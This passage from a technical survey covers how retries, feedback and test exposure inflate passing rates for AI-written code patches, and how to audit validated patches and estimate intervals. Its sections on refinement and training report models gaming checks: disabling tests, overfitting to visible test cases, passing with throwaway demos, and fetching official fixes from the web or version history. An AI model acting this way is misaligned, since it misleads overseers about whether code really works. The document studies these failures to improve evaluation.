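With one try, an easy bug gets a passing patch 62% of the time and a hopeless one 5% of the time, so nearly all passing patches are for easy bugs. After five tries, almost every easy bug has a passing patch, and further tries go to the hopeless ones. Each of those tries still has a 5% chance of producing a passing patch, which is always wrong, so wrong patches accumulate while the share of bugs correctly repaired stays at 48%.

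Someone who sees only the system's own results would see the second column, in which success rises from 34% to 96%.

The number of attempts it takes to get a passing patch is therefore evidence about whether that patch is correct. In practice we don't know beforehand whether a bug is easy, and a long run of failures suggests that it is hard. The number of attempts adds no information if we already know that the bug is easy. In this example, a patch that passes on the first attempt is correct 90% of the time, compared with 23% when the first passing patch comes on the fifth attempt.

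A stricter checker makes many retries much safer, even if it also rejects good patches. Suppose it accepted only 0.5% of wrong patches but rejected half of the correct ones. With one try, the system would correctly repair 15% of bugs. With 50 tries it would repair about 50%, because a model that writes one correct patch for an easy bug will soon write another, and 81% of its validated patches would be correct. This works only if the checker rejects correct patches at random. If it rejects every correct patch for some bug, retries can't repair that bug.

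Difficulty does vary this much in practice. Iyengar looked at 175 systems on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench. Each of 67 issues was resolved by fewer than 5% of the systems, and 26 of those were resolved by none. The 59 PVBench vulnerabilities for which every validated patch was wrong are a worse case than the unresolved issues, because wrong patches for them often passed validation.

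Most of ConFixAgent's correct repairs also came early. In Li and colleagues' main results, 28 of the 33 came on the first attempt, three on the second, and one each on the third and fourth.

### How larger searches found fewer repairs in 2016

Researchers encountered a version of this problem before language models wrote patches. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied SPR and Prophet, two systems that build patches from templates and test the most promising ones first. SPR ranks patches by hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a statistical model trained on fixes by human programmers. Long and Rinard used the 69 genuine bugs among the 105 in GenProg's earlier evaluation.

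Long and Rinard enlarged the search space by letting the systems edit more statements, up to 2,000 instead of 200, and by adding new kinds of edit. This brought correct patches for five more bugs within reach, but Prophet found far fewer of them:

| Prophet's results | Standard search space | Largest search space |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 |
| The first patch to pass was correct | 15 | 6 |
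| A wrong patch passed first | 4 | 11 |
| Nothing passed within 12 hours | 0 | 7 |

SPR's count of correct first patches fell from 11 to 7 when it searched a larger space of possible patches. The larger space took longer to search, so some runs timed out, and it contained many more wrong patches that passed the tests. For most projects, Long and Rinard found hundreds of passing patches for each correct one, and sometimes a thousand. They found only tens for PHP, which had 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other project.

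The extra templates added few correct candidates and many wrong ones, so they lowered *q* while *a* stayed high. Prophet's ranking improved its results in the standard space because it used information that the tests did not contain.

Wu and colleagues argue that sampling many patches from a language model can likewise produce both more valid fixes and more patches that exploit a weak checker. They warn that the 2016 ratios apply only to those older systems. Sampling again from the same model also leaves *q* unchanged for each bug, whereas Long and Rinard changed the mix of candidates.

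### The limits of resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of retries on language models that wrote short Python functions from scratch instead of repairing programs. They checked solutions with the HumanEval benchmark's own tests, then used a much larger set, HumanEval+, to determine which passing solutions were really correct.

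One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also rounded each number down to an integer, so 2.5 would become 2. It passed the original tests because they used only integers.

The share of passing solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues explain this by the same mixture effect, since most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. They also describe it with a two-group model, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and the model's attempts are correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones. The tests accept a quarter of wrong solutions. These values give the last column below:

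| First pass comes at attempt | Correct, half easy and half hopeless | Correct, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 84% |
| 2 | 81% | 58% |
| 3 | 64% | 42% |
| 5 | 23% | 38% |

In the Llama column, the chance that a passing patch is correct levels off at about 37% because the model sometimes solves hard tasks. In the other column, the chance keeps falling towards zero.

If a wrong patch does *c* times as much harm as a correct one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only when a patch that passes at that attempt is correct with probability above *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1 the threshold is 50%, so three attempts are worthwhile in the half-hopeless example. With *c* = 4 the threshold is 80%, which allows two attempts. With *c* = 10 it is 91%, and even the first attempt does more harm than good. This ignores the cost of computing, which would only reduce the number of worthwhile attempts.

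Stroebl and colleagues found similar limits in their experiments. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. With a penalty of 10, their two-group model gave zero as the best number for almost every language model. The error rate rose steeply with retries for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

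They conclude that a weak model often cannot match a strong one by retrying, however much computing it uses. This happens when the strong model's single attempts are correct more often than the weak model's passing solutions. The conclusion depends on the checker. With a proof checker and an adequate specification, the chance *a* that a wrong patch passes is essentially zero, and more attempts can only help.

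### Which model and which checker

Stroebl and colleagues found that stronger models have a lower false validation rate, which is the share of passing solutions that are wrong. Iyengar found that the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong solutions that pass, is higher for stronger models, ranging on HumanEval from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because stronger models produce fewer wrong solutions. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, then at those acceptance rates 88% of the weak model's passing solutions are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

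Iyengar's result probably arises because a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtle ones that simple tests miss. Whatever the reason, *a* depends on the model as well as the checker. A team that switches to a better model should expect fewer wrong patches, but it can't assume that its tests will catch the same share of them.

Iyengar also examined repeating the check instead of the attempt. Running the same deterministic test twice adds nothing, but some systems take a majority vote among language models acting as judges. A vote raises the chance that an accepted answer is correct only if it increases *s*/*a*. On one set of mathematics problems, going from one judge to nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, a larger proportional increase. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight available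 judges, so adding judges mostly repeated the same mistake. On a set of science questions, nine votes did help, cutting the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

### What feedback changes

The calculations so far assume that the model learns nothing from a failed attempt, but many repair loops send the checker's error message back to the model. The message can help the model understand the bug, which raises *q*. It also shows the model what the checker checks, which can raise *a*.

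Suppose a patch fails because the program still reads invalid memory at a certain line. The model may trace the bad value to its source, or it may add a guard at that line. If the next report lists a different line, the model can add another guard there. After a few rounds, the program no longer crashes on the test input, but the error that produced the bad value remains.

Small changes in *q* or *a* can greatly change the odds that a passing patch is correct. The table uses the half-easy, half-hopeless example with five attempts. In the second row, feedback raises *a* by five percentage points per attempt, from 5% on the first to 25% on the fifth. In the third row, *a* stays at 5%, but feedback gives the model a 10% chance of writing a correct patch for a formerly hopeless bug on each attempt after the first.

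| Effect of feedback | Bugs correctly repaired | Validated patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 79% |
| Wrong patches pass more often | 47% | 61% |
| Hard bugs become repairable | 63% | 85% |

A real loop probably has both effects at once, so whether feedback makes validated patches more or less reliable is a matter for measurement.

The simple repair tool that Meta published with AutoPatchBench sends build errors and crash reports back to the model for up to five steps, then starts a new trajectory with an empty context. Meta found that superficial fixes were more frequent when the model retried within the same trajectory, but it gives no figures. The mixture effect could account for part of this difference, because bugs that need retries tend to be harder.

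Using Llama 4 Maverick, the tool produced 73 patches that stopped the crash, 44 of them on the first attempt. The total kept growing up to the tenth iteration, and Meta suggests that more retries could yield better results. But most of the passing patches that Meta's experts reviewed were wrong. In the half-hopeless example, the number of validated patches also keeps growing, long after the number of correct ones has stopped.

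Failed patches can also make later ones worse. According to *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), some failing patches for security bugs introduce new vulnerabilities. Repair tools that build on earlier attempts can't distinguish these patches from other failures, because more than 98% of the failing patches in the paper's experiments failed the same PoC check. Starting afresh avoids this problem but discards what the model learned from earlier attempts. Some systems stop early instead, such as *SAFEdit* (2026), which limits its loop to three rounds because earlier studies had found diminishing returns from more.

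### Refining patches against a generated test

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measures most directly how retries and feedback affect the odds that a passing patch is correct. For each of 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a repair system wrote a patch and a separate tool wrote a test from the issue description. If the patch failed this test, the model received the test, the error logs and other details, and could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. The developers' own tests stayed hidden until the end. A patch counted as overfitted if it passed the generated test but failed the hidden tests or broke existing functionality.

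| Model | Overfitted before refinement | After refinement | Among newly passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |

The overall rates rose by only about three percentage points because the loop added few patches to a large existing group. Most of the patches that passed only after refinement were wrong. Eight of Claude's were correct, but the net gain was five, because one of those issues already had a patch that passed the hidden tests and the loop broke two other patches that had been correct.

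In one issue, Django, a Python web framework, displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double. The generated test checked one simple value. After the first patch failed, the model wrote another that converted the value to JSON and showed an empty placeholder if the conversion failed. This patch passed the generated test but failed the hidden test, because the hidden test also included a value that JSON cannot represent, which Django should still display as text.

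These results don't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of how hard the issues were. The loop ran only on issues where the first patch had failed the generated test, and these were probably harder than average. A fair comparison would give the model the same number of fresh attempts at the same issues, without feedback.

Ahmed and colleagues tried giving the model less information. With the test hidden but other details still visible, Claude's loop produced 18 newly passing patches, 13 of them wrong. When Claude learned little more than whether the patch had passed, the loop produced 14, eight of them wrong. GPT-4o's share of wrong patches was higher with less information than with the full details. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they don't suggest that hiding the test solves the problem. Even if the model learns only that a patch failed, it can try something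 else, and the loop still stops at the first patch that passes, whether or not it is correct.

Replacing the generated tests in the loop with the developers' hidden tests helped much more. Only 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's then broke existing functionality. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the hidden tests could no longer detect overfitting once they were part of the loop.

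Wu and colleagues take from this study the general rule that once a test result has influenced a patch, passing that test is no longer independent evidence about the patch. The test can still catch later regressions, but the final judgement of the patch needs a held-out check. They caution that the study doesn't show that every kind of test-guided refinement makes patches worse.

A repair loop can also make its checks stricter as it runs. In *P2Patch* (2026), a system for repairing vulnerabilities, an automated attacker looks for ways around each patch, and all later patches must block every bypass it confirms. The final patch must also pass differential regression checks. The model gets plenty of feedback, but it becomes harder for a superficial fix to pass.

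Coding agents show similar behaviour outside repair when the target stays fixed. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked models to build AI agents that met a written requirement and showed them some of the test cases. On one benchmark, two DeepSeek models wrote instructions specific to the kinds of task they could see. Their scores rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible cases, and both fell by about 15 points on the held-out ones. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents with access to the tests passed them with a throwaway demo, while the library they were supposed to build was unused or missing.

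### Training on the checker

Feedback within a loop affects one bug at a time, but developers can also use a checker during training, by rewarding a model whenever its code passes. The average reward is then the chance of passing, *qs* + (1 − *q*)*a*, where *q* is the chance that the code is correct, *s* is the chance that correct code passes, and *a* is the chance that wrong code passes. Training can increase this average by making correct code more likely, or by making the model's wrong code more likely to pass. The reward doesn't favour correct code over wrong code that passes, because both earn the same amount.

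Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that both happen. Ahmed and colleagues cite work by Baker and others in which this kind of training led frontier models to disable tests instead of improving the code. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models in an environment where cheating was possible, then gave them different coding tasks. It measured the share of passing solutions that cheated, which is more informative than the share of all solutions because the checker already rejects failing solutions. That share rose for every model and reached 41% for one. The environment was built to study cheating, so this figure is not an estimate for commercial models.

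Some shortcuts produce correct patches. During the training described in *Maco-RL* (2026), models earned rewards by finding the official fix in a project's version history or by copying working code from elsewhere on the machine. Models did the same in its early tests on SWE-bench Verified. A held-out test would rightly accept such a patch, but the model has only shown that it can find an existing fix, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet. *Maco-RL* removed the exposed copies and restored the protected test files before scoring, so that changes to the tests could not affect the result.

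Stricter checkers make better rewards, and Meta suggests using AutoPatchBench's tools as rewards. But a model trained against those tools may learn to write wrong patches that they miss. Anyone who still uses the tools to accept that model's patches would need to remeasure the tools' false acceptance rate with a check not used in training.

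## Measuring soundness: auditing the patches that passed

To measure a repair system's false validation rate, someone has to judge a sample of its validated patches without relying on the system's own checker. An audit of this kind has seven steps:

1. Write down what counts as a correct patch.
2. Draw a random sample of validated patches.
3. Run held-out checks on them.
4. Compare their behaviour with that of a reference patch, if one exists.
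5. Have people judge the differences.
6. Put the cases they can't decide in a separate "uncertain" class.
7. Report the counts at every step, with an interval around the final rate.

### The definition, the sample and the held-out check

An audit starts by defining "correct" because the definition can change the result a great deal. *CodeMechanic* (2026), which presents a vulnerability mitigation tool, graded the tool's 51 patches that had passed PoC replay. It found 34 acceptable mitigations, but only 17 patches equivalent to the developers' repair. If "correct" means equivalent, two thirds of the 51 are wrong, and under a looser definition the share is much lower. One of the paper's categories covers patches that block the reported memory access but leave other faults that the developers fixed at the same time. An auditor who hasn't decided beforehand how to count such patches will have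 to decide case by case.

An audit also needs a rule for classifying partial fixes. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) labels a patch "partial" if it contains a relevant defence but leaves a plausible way to exploit the program. Such patches are incorrect if a correct patch must remove the bug.

The sample has to represent the patches that the system delivers. Suppose a system has delivered 900 patches that passed on the first attempt and 100 that needed retries. An auditor checks 50 of each and finds 5 wrong in the first group and 25 in the second. Pooling the groups gives an error rate of 30%, which is too high because retried patches make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the output. Weighting each group by its share of the output gives 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50%, or 14%.

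Choosing cases that look suspicious causes a similar problem. Wu and colleagues discuss an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI selected because models solved them inconsistently. Such a sample is good for finding problems, but it can't show how common they are in the whole benchmark.

Wu and colleagues point out that hiding a test's code doesn't make the test held out if its pass or fail result helped choose the patch. Even a fully hidden test may contain the same mistake as the patch if the same model wrote both.

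### Meta's audit of 73 patches

An audit that Meta published with AutoPatchBench in 2025 shows how much each check contributes. It used 113 bugs in C and C++ programs, each with its cause in a single function. All 73 patches that Meta's tool produced with Llama 4 Maverick compiled and stopped the reported crash.

Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes, and 44 patches passed. Of those, 12 also passed a differential test against the developers' fix. Neither check had been used to produce the patches. Security experts reviewed all 44 and judged five correct, all of which had passed the differential test.

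| Checks passed | Patches | Judged correct | False validation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and PoC | 73 | 5 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Also ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 | 5 | 89% | 76–95% |
| Also differential testing | 12 | 5 | 58% | 32–81% |

The first row counts the 29 patches that failed fuzzing as wrong, because the experts didn't review them. This assumption is probably close to the truth. An unrelated old bug could crash a correctly patched program, but Meta had excluded cases in which the developers' own fix failed fuzzing.

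The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples better than the usual "plus or minus" calculation. For a share *p* observed in *n* patches, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The experts' verdicts also make it possible to grade the differential test:

| | Passed differential test | Failed it | Total |
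|---|---|---|---|
| Experts judged correct | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Experts judged wrong | 7 | 32 | 39 |
| Total | 12 | 32 | 44 |

The test's precision, the share of accepted patches that were correct, was 5 out of 12, or 41.7%. This is one minus the false validation rate. Its recall, the share of correct patches it accepted, was 5 out of 5, or 100%. Its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong patches it accepted, was 7 out of 39, or 18%. The test rejected most wrong patches, but most of the patches it accepted were still wrong because 39 of the 44 it received were wrong.

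Meta also reports that the test was 84.1% accurate, agreeing with the experts on 37 of 44 patches. But accuracy is a poor measure when most of the patches are wrong. A test that rejected all 44 would have scored 88.6%.

The 100% recall is based on only five patches, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 100%. It also does not account for correct patches that fuzzing may have removed earlier.

### How the differential test works

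The model and the developers may have changed different functions, so Meta's test has to find a point in the program where it can compare the effects of both patches. It records the chain of calls that leads to each patched function and finds the deepest function that the chains share. Suppose `main` calls `parse`, and `parse` calls `read_header` and `copy_body`. If the developers changed `read_header` and the model changed `copy_body`, the shared function is `parse`. The test then compares the two versions one level higher, in `main`, where the effects of both patches should be visible after `parse` returns.

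A script stops both programs there with a debugger and compares arguments, return values and local variables. It repeats this for many inputs that the fuzzer generated. If the values differ, the patch fails.

The test can go wrong in several ways:

- **Timeouts.** If the analysis times out on both versions, Meta counts their behaviour as the same. A wrong patch can pass because the program is slow to analyse.
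- **Values that vary between runs.** The script runs each input three times and ignores values that change. It also ignores any field with "build" or "time" in its name, because these had caused false alarms. This would hide an error in a field called `timeout`.
- **Code that never runs.** For several bugs, the PoC never reached the point in the developers' version where the debugger was supposed to stop. The script then had no states to compare.
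- **Harmless differences.** Two correct patches can leave different values in local variables. None of the five correct patches failed for this reason, but five is too few to rule it out.

### PatchDiff and the uncertain majority

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, audited 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, drawn from three repair systems. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed.

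They then used PatchDiff, their tool for generating tests that tell two patches apart. PatchDiff finds functions that lead to the changed code and that the developers' tests call directly. For up to ten of these functions, it gives a language model both patches and prompts it to write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. It then runs each test 20 times on each version. A test counts only if it passes all 20 times on one version and fails at least once on the other, which removes most tests that fail at random.

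PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches (29.6%). Only 45 of these were among the 68 that had failed the developers' tests, so the two checks mostly caught different patches. Neither check flagged the remaining 594.

To see which differences were errors, Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain.

One of the incorrect patches was for the mathematics library SymPy. When a setting called `evaluate` was off, creating a point with real coordinates wrongly raised an error about imaginary ones. The patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off, which stopped the false error but also let through points with imaginary coordinates.

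One patch was for a crash in the plotting library Matplotlib that happened when a user saved a figure object to a file. The patch dropped the figure's link to its drawing area before saving and left that link empty after loading, while the developers' fix kept the drawing area accessible after loading. It was unclear from the issue which behaviour the users wanted, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether the patch was correct.

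Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the 877 patches were incorrect. They apply the 22 out of 77 to all 260 patches that behaved differently, then add the 23 that had failed only the developers' tests. This in effect treats the uncertain patches as correct, and other choices give very different results:

| Treatment of the 51 uncertain patches | Estimated wrong patches | Share of 877 |
|---|---|---|
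| Count them as correct | 97 | 11% |
| Leave them out of the sample | 243 | 28% |
| Count them as wrong | 270 | 31% |

All three rows also assume that the 594 unflagged patches were correct. The sampling error in the first row is only about three percentage points either way, so the unclear requirements add much more uncertainty than the sample size does. Labeling every patch "correct" or "incorrect" would have hidden that uncertainty.

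PatchDiff and Meta's differential test both need a reference patch. New bugs don't have one, so Wu and colleagues suggest instead using requirements-based tests, explicit contracts, checks that existing behaviour hasn't changed, or maintainer review.

### How far human judges agree

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes how an expert reviewer works out the cause of the bug from the crash report and the PoC, then decides whether the patch removes that cause or only guards the place where the program crashed. The paper calls this process usually reliable but too laborious for a large backlog.

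Reviewers don't always agree on whether a patch is correct. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five independent judgements for each. All five agreed on only 118 patches (62%). An audit with a single reviewer can't show how many of its labels another reviewer would dispute. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* uses a safeguard that takes less work than five reviews of every patch. One author reviews all the flagged cases, and another independently recodes 20% of the data.

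Reviewers may also defer to a tool that has already labelled a patch. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a way to limit this in an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified. The audit looked for faulty tasks rather than faulty patches. Five engineers reviewed each task that an automatic filter had flagged. They formed their own judgement from the task, tests and reference solution before seeing the automated analysis, and escalated disagreements.

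The engineers found 34.1% of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, compared with 27.4% in a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher. They named weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the parallel review. The two estimates differ by more than a factor of two on the fault that matters most for soundness.

Reviewers can mislabel patches. In another study that Wu and colleagues cite, researchers ran generated tests on 257 patches that earlier reviewers had labelled correct. The tests raised 16 alarms, of which ten exposed mistaken labels and six were false.

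### Patches that maintainers would not merge

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether projects would merge AI-written patches, meaning accept them into their main code. Four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see how often the tests reject good patches.

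The maintainers weren't told whether a human or a model had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR uses this figure as a baseline and divides each model's merge rate by it. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

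This doesn't mean that half of the patches were incorrect. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

| Main reason | Is the patch incorrect? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't resolve the issue, or it has bugs | Yes |
| It breaks other code | Yes |
| Its code is verbose or doesn't follow the project's standards | Not for this reason |

According to The Decoder, many rejections were for functional errors rather than style, but the proportion varied by model. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models, and the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality. A model's merge rate can therefore rise because it writes tidier code, even if its false validation rate stays the same. An audit should record functional correctness and code quality separately, since a team may be willing to tidy up a correct patch but not to deploy a wrong one.

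METR's figures have other limits. The maintainers had no automated tests to run, so they may have missed some bugs. The models had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. The newest model dates from September 2025.

### A record of the evidence

These audits are hard to compare because they differ in their tests, their judges and their treatment of doubtful cases. Wu and colleagues proposed a five-part record in November 2026 that makes such differences visible. The last column below fills it in for Meta's audit:

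| Part | What to record | Meta's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Test origin and exposure | Who made each test, and what the repair system saw of it | The system saw build errors and PoC results, but not the fuzzing or differential test |
| Scope | Which behaviour the tests cover | Crashes during ten minutes of fuzzing, and program state near the patches |
| Oracle | Where the expected results come from | No crash, and agreement with the developers' fix |
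| Execution | What actually ran, including errors, timeouts and repeats | Three runs per input, with double timeouts counted as agreement |
| Adjudication | Who judged the patches, by what rules, and with how much disagreement | Security experts judged 44 patches, with no uncertain class |

How tests are run and their results are read can matter as much as the tests themselves. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of SWE-bench that corrected the program for reading test logs. That correction alone changed the recorded results of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

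The five parts don't add up to a score, because strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. For example, a test that nobody saw in advance is of little use if its expected result is wrong. Wu and colleagues also recommend reporting the number of candidates, the stopping rule, the number of patches left after each check, and the resources the checks used. They haven't yet tested whether different people would fill in the record the same way, or whether using the record leads to better decisions.

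### How the test setup changes the result

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much an evaluation's setup affects its results. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust. Each bug came with a PoC, the project's existing tests, and a test the developers added with their fix. The agents never saw the added test, so it served as a held-out check.

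The newest of their three models passed many more PoCs than the oldest, but many of its patches still failed the developers' test:

| Model | Passed PoC | Of these, failed developers' test | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 | 38 | 44% | 34–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 41 | 43% | 34–53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | 33 | 33% | 24–42% |

The projects' existing tests hardly helped tell good patches from bad, since 95% to 97% of all cases passed them whichever model wrote the patch. The share that failed the developers' test only approximates the false validation rate, because such tests can also reject correct patches.

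Le and colleagues then kept the model fixed, using Sonnet 4.0, and changed what the agent was told. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Bugs and information given | Passed PoC | Passed developers' test | Approximate share of PoC passes that failed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in C/C++, no build or test instructions | 18 | 7 | 61% |
| The same, with instructions | 23 | 9 | 61% |
| 62 in Go, PoC hidden | 43 | 26 | 40% |
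| The same, PoC shown | 59 | 30 | 49% |

The shares are approximate because a patch can pass the developers' test and fail the PoC, but this happened in only one of the 734 results across all the experiments.

Build instructions let the agent check its own work, which raised the number of passing patches in C and C++ without making them more reliable. In Go, showing the agent the PoC added 16 passing patches, but the number that also passed the developers' test rose by only four. The Go PoCs were short programs that showed which function failed and how. In C and C++, where the PoC was usually just a file of input data, showing it made no difference to either number. Each condition ran only once, so the smaller differences could be chance. But a false validation rate measured with the PoC hidden may not hold when the agent can see it.

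Le and colleagues also found faults in the test setup itself, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5:

- **Leaked answers.** One agent searched the web and fetched the official fix. Another found a nearly identical earlier fix in the project's version history. A third could read the folder that held the answers. Their patches pass every test, which makes the system look more reliable than it would be on a new bug.
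- **Colliding tests.** An agent fixed a bug in the web framework Fiber correctly and updated a test file. The developers' test changed the same file, so the evaluator couldn't install it and recorded a failure. This makes the false validation rate look too high.
- **Hidden delays.** Claude Code sent each shell command to a second model for a safety check. The researchers' setup didn't connect to that model, so each command waited about two minutes. Large projects ran out of time, and the results looked like failures of the model.

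In a full run, such faults affected from about 5% of cases (the readable answer folder) to 32% (colliding tests). An auditor can avoid the first two by removing the version history and network access, keeping the answers outside the agent's container, and restoring test files before the final check. Failures to install or run a test belong in a separate category.

Le and colleagues checked 13 existing benchmarks and datasets for the problems they had identified. Each of the five that researchers use with AI agents had at least one of these problems, and none of the 13 fully blocked internet access.

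### How wide the interval should be

Li and colleagues don't report how many validated patches ConFixAgent's 5.4% false validation rate is based on, but their other results allow an estimate. Of the 215 attempts (five runs on 43 programs), 76%, or about 163, ended in a correct repair. If those repairs made up 94.6% of the validated patches, about 170 patches were validated and about nine of them were wrong. Wilson's formula then gives an interval of roughly 3% to 10% for the false validation rate.

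Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats repeated runs on the same program as independent. At the other extreme, if all five runs on a program always had the same outcome, the 170 patches would be only as informative as 34, with about two wrong, and the interval would be 2% to 19%. The true uncertainty is between these two extremes.

One remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling bugs instead of patches. The auditor randomly draws as many bugs as the audited set contains, with repeats allowed, and computes the rate from all the patches for the drawn bugs. After the auditor does this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. METR used this method, known as the bootstrap, but resampled individual patches. The five models it tested worked on the same 95 issues, so its intervals may be somewhat too narrow. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty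 in the 68% baseline, which is based on 47 patches and could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

Adding more bugs narrows the confidence interval much more than adding runs on the same programs. An auditor needs about 460 validated patches, each for a different bug, to measure a false validation rate near 5% to within two percentage points, but only about 90 to measure a rate near 40% to within ten points. If an audit of 30 such patches finds no errors, the false validation rate could still be as high as about 10%.

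## Measuring completeness: where correct patches are lost

Improving a repair system requires knowing why it left some bugs unrepaired, which its completeness doesn't show. For example, a better model won't help with a bug that the detector never reports.

### Five stages of loss

| Stage | What goes wrong | How to measure the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The detector never reports the bug | Run the detector on programs with known bugs |
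| Context | The model doesn't see the code it needs | Check whether the prompt contains the code that the reference patch changes |
| Generation | The model never writes a correct patch | Have people judge all the candidates, including the rejected ones |
| Checking | The checker refuses a correct patch | Run the checker on patches already known to be correct |
| Budget | Attempts, time or money run out too soon | Raise the limit for the unrepaired bugs |

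Completeness is the product of the five stages' success rates, where each rate counts only the bugs that got through the earlier stages. A system that keeps 90% of the remaining bugs at every stage repairs 59% of all bugs, and perfecting one stage would raise this to just 66%.

An evaluator can locate where correct patches are lost by recording the first stage at which repair failed for each unrepaired bug. Fixing that stage may not be enough, because repair of the same bug can fail again at a later stage. A wrong patch that passes validation early can also prevent a correct repair by ending the search before the model writes a correct patch.

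### The programs missing from ConFixAgent's 77%

Li and colleagues report that ConFixAgent repaired 33 of 43 programs:

| Kind of bug | Programs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Data races, atomicity violations and order violations | 33 | 29 (88%) |
| Resource deadlocks | 3 | 3 |
| Communication deadlocks | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 33 (77%) |

In a resource deadlock, each thread in a circle holds a lock that the next one needs. In a communication deadlock, a thread waits for a signal that never comes. ConFixAgent repaired four of the ten deadlocks, all of which were of these two kinds.

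ConFixAgent repaired 27 to 29 of the 33 non-deadlock bugs in each of five runs, so results varied little between runs. The choice of programs adds more uncertainty, since a sample of 43 gives a 95% interval of 62% to 87% for the overall repair rate.

Li and colleagues also excluded 14 programs from JaConTeBe, the collection of Java concurrency bugs. One came from the database library DBCP, three from the Groovy language and ten from the Java development kit. In four, the bug lay outside the source code that ConFixAgent works on, and in the other ten, JPF could not expose it.

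These exclusions are reasonable in a comparison of how well different tools write patches. But Li and colleagues present ConFixAgent as an end-to-end system, and anyone who ran it on those ten programs would get no repair, because the loop starts only when JPF reports a bug. By our calculation, counting the excluded programs as failures lowers completeness considerably:

| Programs counted | Repaired | Completeness |
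|---|---|---|
| The 43 tested | 33 | 77% |
| Also the 10 whose bug JPF could not expose | 33 of 53 | 62% |
| Also the 4 with a bug outside the source code | 33 of 57 | 58% |

The total may be 58 programs, because Li and colleagues mention one more excluded program, `log4j3`, that is in none of the groups they list. That would make the last figure 57%.

Ten of the 57 programs were lost because JPF failed to expose the bug, as many as were lost in all the later stages combined. At least some of these excluded bugs were repairable, since Li and colleagues state that HIPPODROME repaired four of them, including `log4j3`.

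Even the 58% figure covers only bugs that somebody had already found and collected. A team can estimate the detection loss for its own software by restoring old bugs from the version history, or planting new ones, and counting how many the detector reports. The old bugs should include some that users or reviewers found, because a detector will do well on bugs it originally found itself.

### The code and the bug report

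ConFixAgent's extractor removes most of the program before the model sees it, so it could remove code that the repair needs. The extractor assumes that two memory accesses whose order never changes are unlikely to cause a concurrency bug, which may sometimes be false. To test for this, Li and colleagues had the model try to repair each program five times with the full code and five times with the filtered code. If the model repaired a bug at least once with the full code, it also did so at least once with the filtered code.

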